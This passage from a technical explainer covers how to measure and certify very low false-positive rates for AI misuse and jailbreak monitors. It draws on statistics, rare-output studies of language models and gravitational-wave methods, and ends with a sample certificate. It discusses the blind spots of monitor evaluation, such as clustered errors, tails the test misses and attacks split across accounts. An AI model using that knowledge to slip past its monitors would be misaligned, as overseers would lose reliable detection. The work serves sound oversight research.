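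False positives are best counted in a shadow deployment, where the monitor flags requests but doesn't block them. When a monitor blocks a harmless request, the user may reword it and trigger the monitor again, which inflates the count.

The jailbreak monitor of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic in shadow mode, so its FPR on that traffic is at most about 500 in a million. Reading the flags would lower this figure much only if many of them were correct. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen flags and found 20 correct, the estimate would fall only to 490 in a million.

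Reviewing the flagged conversations isn't enough to measure recall, because recall also depends on the harmful conversations that the monitor missed. In the example, the 90 correct flags would be 90% of the harmful conversations if the monitor missed ten, but 8% if it missed 1,000. The flagged conversations would look the same in either case. The company therefore has to measure recall on test attacks, and the result holds only for attacks of that kind.

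### When the cases are not independent

The company can count the false flags in traffic that the monitor has already scored, but it needs a confidence bound to predict the false-positive rate on future traffic. The number of users can matter more for that bound than the number of conversations, because a person whose work triggers the monitor today will probably trigger it again tomorrow.

Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size:

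effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per user and ρ is the correlation between errors on two cases from the same user. If 100,000 users supply 100 conversations each and ρ is 0.1, the ten million conversations provide as much information as about 917,000 independent ones. That is too few to certify an error rate of one in a million, even if the monitor raises no false flags.

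A company can see whether errors cluster only if its test produces some false flags. Suppose the 80 false flags above came from 20 users with four each. The company then has 20 independent incidents, with a 95% upper limit of 29.1. At four flags per incident, that is 116 flags in 100 million conversations, or 1.16 in a million, so the monitor fails.

Physicists searching for gravitational waves, ripples in space-time from events such as black-hole mergers, group false alarms in a similar way. *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (2015) describes software that keeps only the strongest candidate in each window of typically ten seconds, because one burst of noise can set off many detections.

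Sampling a small fraction of conversations from many users reduces the problem. If a typical user has 21 conversations a week and the company samples one in 70, most users contribute none or one. Automated scripts can still contribute thousands, so the company should limit how many conversations it takes from any one account.

### Repeated looks and reused test sets

The 95% confidence also holds only if the company decides the sample size in advance. Suppose it instead works down the earlier table, checking the result at 3.0 million cases, then at 4.7 million and so on, and stops as soon as the monitor passes. A monitor with a true FPR of exactly one in a million would then pass about 13% of the time instead of 5%, and it would eventually pass if the company could keep adding cases and checking indefinitely.

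A time-uniform test allows the company to look after every case. One version compares two possible rates, 0.5 and one in a million, and certifies the monitor when

2⁻ˣ × exp(0.5 × n ÷ 1,000,000) ≥ 20

The left side is how many times more probable x false positives in n cases are at the lower rate than at the higher one. If the monitor's true FPR is one in a million or higher, the left side has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by the same argument as for the sequential probability ratio test.

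This test needs 6.0 million cases with no false positives, 7.4 million with one, 12.9 million with five and 19.9 million with ten. That is two to three million more than the fixed tests need, and a large service collects that many extra cases in under an hour. But a monitor with a true FPR between about 0.72 and 1 in a million will usually fail no matter how long the test runs. Confidence sequences, which Herbert Robbins and colleagues developed in the 1960s, avoid this problem by taking many possible rates into account. A confidence sequence gives an upper bound after every case, and all of these bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

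Reusing a test set is a more serious mistake. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags ten of ten million conversations, and the company adds those ten to the training data and tests again on the same ten million. The new monitor may clear all ten and appear to have an FPR below 0.3 in a million, yet have learned little about the other strange conversations users will send next week. A large service gets a new test set within hours, so it should discard each one after a single use.

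### Groups with much higher rates

A monitor's overall FPR can be very low even when its FPR for a small group is very high. If biologists account for one conversation in 1,000, a monitor with an overall FPR of 0.96 in a million could have an FPR of 960 in a million for biologists and zero for everyone else. If all the false positives were instead in a language that accounts for one conversation in 10,000, the FPR for that language would be almost 1%.

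Certifying one in a million for each group takes at least three million harmless conversations from that group. At 100 million conversations a day across all users, that is 30 days of traffic for the biologists and 300 days for the rare language. Conversations from a small group also come from fewer users, so they count as fewer independent conversations. If a company certifies 20 groups and wants 95% confidence in all the results together, the minimum rises to about 6 million conversations per group.

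For most groups, a looser bound is more realistic. One day's traffic includes 100,000 conversations with biologists, and if the monitor wrongly flags 30 of them, the FPR for biologists is below about 410 in a million. That bound is far above the overall target, but biologists would learn much more about what to expect from it than from the average FPR.

The company also has to identify the groups. Language is easy to detect, but recognizing biologists requires either information from the user or another classifier, which will make its own errors. Grouping conversations by topic is simpler.

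### Sampling suspicious cases more heavily

A company may have plenty of traffic but a monitor that is too expensive to run on all of it. Like the enhanced-bias sample at ATLAS, stratified sampling tests a larger share of the suspicious cases and uses weights to correct for the difference. Suppose a company tries an expensive new monitor on 100 million conversations that its current monitor has scored:

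| Current monitor's score | Conversations | Share tested | Tests | Each false flag counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 10,000 | All | 10,000 | 1 |
| Rest of the top 1% | 990,000 | 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Everything else | 99 million | 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The company runs the new monitor 29,800 times instead of 100 million. If the two monitors mostly agree, the estimate will usually be close to the truth. The upper bound is much looser, because even with no false flags in the bottom group, 9,900 tests can only show that the group's FPR is below about 300 in a million. A single false flag there would add 100 in a million to the estimate.

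The company can solve this by making the current monitor the first stage of a cascade that automatically clears the bottom 99% of conversations. The new monitor then can't flag those conversations, so they add nothing to the false-positive rate. If the company also tests one in ten of the middle group and finds no false flags, that group adds at most 0.3 in a million to the rate. The whole test takes about 109,000 runs.

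Importance sampling extends this idea by drawing cases from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common. With p(x) for the ordinary probability of case x and q(x) for its probability under the altered distribution,

estimated rate = average of (p(x) ÷ q(x)) × event(x), over cases drawn from q

where event(x) is 1 if the rare event happens and 0 otherwise. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results. The estimates matched those from repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

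The method works because a language model assigns a known probability to each of its answers. Nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular conversation, so a company can't calculate the weights for real traffic. The company could still use the method for narrower estimates, such as how often the model's answers to one harmless question would trigger a false flag. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm a probability of one in a million.

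### Extrapolating from less extreme scores

A service with 100,000 harmless test conversations can't count its way to one in a million. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For most smooth distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If k of n harmless scores exceed u, then for a higher threshold t

FPR(t) ≈ (k ÷ n) × (1 + ξ × (t − u) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

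The scale σ and the shape ξ come from fitting the k highest scores. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, and a negative one means scores have an upper limit. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exponential.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations have a logit above 2, and the fit gives σ = 0.8 and ξ = 0. Then

FPR(t) ≈ 0.01 × exp(−(t − 2) ÷ 0.8)

which reaches one in a million at a logit of about 9.4. Because of sampling error in σ and ξ, the 95% upper bound at that threshold is about six in a million. That is five times tighter than the 30 in a million the company would get by counting no flags among 100,000 conversations. The result is sensitive to ξ, however. If the true value were 0.05, which 1,000 scores can't reliably distinguish from zero, the FPR would be about five in a million.

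The upper bound also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. Suppose one harmless conversation in 100,000 comes from a laboratory tool whose output always scores above 9.4. These conversations add ten in a million to the FPR. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case the fit would look perfect even though the true FPR was 11 in a million. If the sample contained one, it would be a single outlier among 1,000 scores and might barely change the fit.

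A company should expect rare clusters like these, since its false positives tend to come from specialists and unusual software. So although extrapolation is useful for choosing a first threshold on a new product, a certificate shouldn't depend on it.

### Tests of extrapolation on language models

No published test has extrapolated a monitor's false-positive rate to one in a million and then checked the result against real traffic. The closest evidence comes from studies of rare outputs.

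Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built an early benchmark of methods for estimating how often small language models would choose a particular token next when given random inputs. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true values with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling did best. The worst method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and it was barely better than guessing the same value for every token. This result is a good reason not to use the normal model from earlier sections for certification.

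Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied larger models and more realistic behaviour, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. For each query they calculated p, the probability that the model would produce the behaviour, and converted it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = a × ψ + b

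This is the generalised Pareto formula with ξ equal to zero. Forecasts made from 900 queries of the highest probability among 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the truth for 86% of the misuse tests.

Another of their tests, which is closer to measuring an FPR, forecast the share of queries whose probability would exceed a limit so high that too few evaluation queries had reached it to measure the share directly. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about six or seven on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores gave errors of more than 2,000-fold. The extreme-value method is clearly better, but an error of a factor of six or seven in either direction would leave a company unsure whether its FPR was one in a million or one in 150,000. The test conditions were also favourable, because the evaluation queries came from the same distribution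 as the later ones.

Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this was a very short extrapolation, to a group only a little more than twice as large. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. If monitors are similarly sensitive to wording, a small test set could easily miss the phrasings that cause most false flags.

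In the newest of these studies, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, return to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They found that importance sampling often estimated the rarest probabilities as exactly zero, because it never found an input that produced the target token. Their own method, an adaptation of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

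P(score ≥ t) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ t given score ≥ the last level)

The method estimates a probability of one in a million by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each about one in ten. At each step, it keeps the cases above the current level, copies them and alters the copies slightly to get new cases. Since text is hard to alter slightly, Parulekar and Liu alter the model's internal activations instead. Their estimates were centred closer to the true values than those of the best earlier activation-based method, but varied more from token to token.

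A developer could apply the same method to a probe, which also reads activations. But the altered activations follow a distribution that the method has fitted, and some of Parulekar and Liu's estimates were far too low because the real tail had a different shape from the fitted one. For a certificate, an underestimate is more harmful than an overestimate.

### Extra trials from recombined data

Gravitational-wave and biometrics researchers measure much lower error rates than their data would seem to allow, because they combine the same records in many ways.

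LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, has two detectors so far apart that a wave can take up to 10 milliseconds to travel between them. Noise can trigger both at almost the same moment by chance. To find out how often, physicists shift one detector's record by more than the travel time and search again. No real wave can then line up with itself, so they treat every match as an accident. Repeating this with many different shifts gives

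background time = T² ÷ δ

where T is the length of the recording and δ is the step between shifts. With 16 days of data and steps of 0.1 seconds, this comes to about 600,000 years.

The LIGO and Virgo collaborations used about ten million time shifts in *GW150914* (2016) to assess the first gravitational wave detected. In the resulting 608,000 years of background, no accidental match was as strong as the signal. The chance of such a match in 16 days was therefore below 7 in 100 million, or 2 in 10 million after they allowed for searching three classes of signal. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) reports that an analysis with three times as much data still found no accidental match as strong, which put the false-alarm rate below one in 1.7 million years.

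Shifting the data can't add evidence forever, because every shift reuses the same noise. Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues (2009), in *On the background estimation by time slides*, derived the error. If the recording has N short intervals, the detectors trigger in a share p and q of them, and the physicists use R shifts, then

(relative error)² ≈ (1/R + p + q) ÷ (N × p × q)

Adding more shifts shrinks only the first term. In the paper's example with two equally noisy detectors, the error falls from about 30% at 100 shifts to a minimum of 2%. If one detector triggers only once, every accidental match involves that one trigger, and the error never falls below 100%.

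The noise must also be stable over time and independent between detectors. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), which describes the methods behind a recent catalogue of detections, notes that the noise is roughly stable for tens of seconds but changes over longer periods. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) explains that two detectors at the same site share disturbances. When one detector's record is shifted in time, these disturbances no longer coincide, so the estimated false-alarm rate is too low.

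Even this well-studied noise has rare clusters. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) describes a separate search that sorted candidates into three classes. Short disturbances called blip glitches caused many strong false alarms in one class, while such alarms were more than 100 times rarer in another. Because the physicists compared each candidate only with its own class, blip glitches did not hide signals in the others. An AI company could similarly set a separate threshold for biology conversations, as long as it divided its allowed error among the classes.

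Biometrics researchers get extra trials by comparing everyone with everyone else. *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023) explains that N people form N(N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. About 2,450 people give three million pairs, which would be enough to bound a false-match rate at one in a million if the pairs were independent. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) cites reported false-match rates as low as 10^−9.6, or about one in four billion.

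The pairs are not independent, however, because one person with a common-looking face appears in 2,449 of them. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) discusses a fingerprint test that compared 20 prints with 25 others, giving 500 comparisons from only 45 prints. Fallahi and colleagues treat pairs as independent and acknowledge that their method gives only a lower limit on the uncertainty.

Most AI monitoring doesn't allow anything similar, because a false flag usually comes from a single conversation, whereas a false match involves two separately collected records. A company with two monitors could pair one monitor's score on each conversation with the other's score on a different conversation, but this would repeat the mistake with detectors at the same site. Both monitors make errors on the same strange conversations, and the pairing would remove the correlation between their errors.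 In the earlier example of two monitors with a correlation of 0.5, the estimated combined FPR would be one in a million, while the true figure would be 54 in a million.

Wu and Hilton recombined samples inside the model by splitting each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combining every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. An overestimate is the safer error for a certificate, but the method is not guaranteed to overestimate for a given monitor.

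Recombination could work for rules that link separate accounts. Suppose a monitor flags two accounts when they send matching pieces of a dangerous question within the same hour. Unrelated users would match only by accident, and 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs. The company could shift each account's record by a different number of weeks and count the matches that remain. This count would underestimate false alarms with a shared cause, such as a class of students working on the same assignment.

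### A model certificate

A certificate should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the test. The following example uses the invented figures from this section.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Version and threshold, both fixed before the test began |
| Traffic | Random sample of 100 million conversations from the public chat service, in all languages; no agents or business customers |
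| Period | One full week, in shadow mode |
| Unit | One conversation, however many times the monitor flags it |
| Flags | 170, of which reviewers confirmed 90 as harmful; the other 80, including doubtful ones, count as false |
| Users | The 80 false flags came from 80 different users |
| Bound | FPR below 0.96 in a million |
| Confidence | 95%, from one test of a size chosen in advance |
| Biology conversations | 30 false flags in 100,000; FPR below 410 in a million, with separate 95% confidence |
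| Recall | Not covered; in a separate test, the monitor caught 90 of 100 held-out attacks |
| Expiry | At the next change to the monitor, the model or the rules, and after one month at the latest |

The certificate should come with the written rules that define a harmful conversation. The one-month limit is based on a judgement about how quickly harmless traffic drifts, and a service whose users change quickly might need a shorter limit.

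An outside auditor could check much of this with little work. The auditor would choose the random sample, confirm that the company ran the stated version of the monitor on it, and read the 170 flagged conversations. Privacy rules might limit who can read those conversations, but the auditor would not need access to the other 99,999,830.
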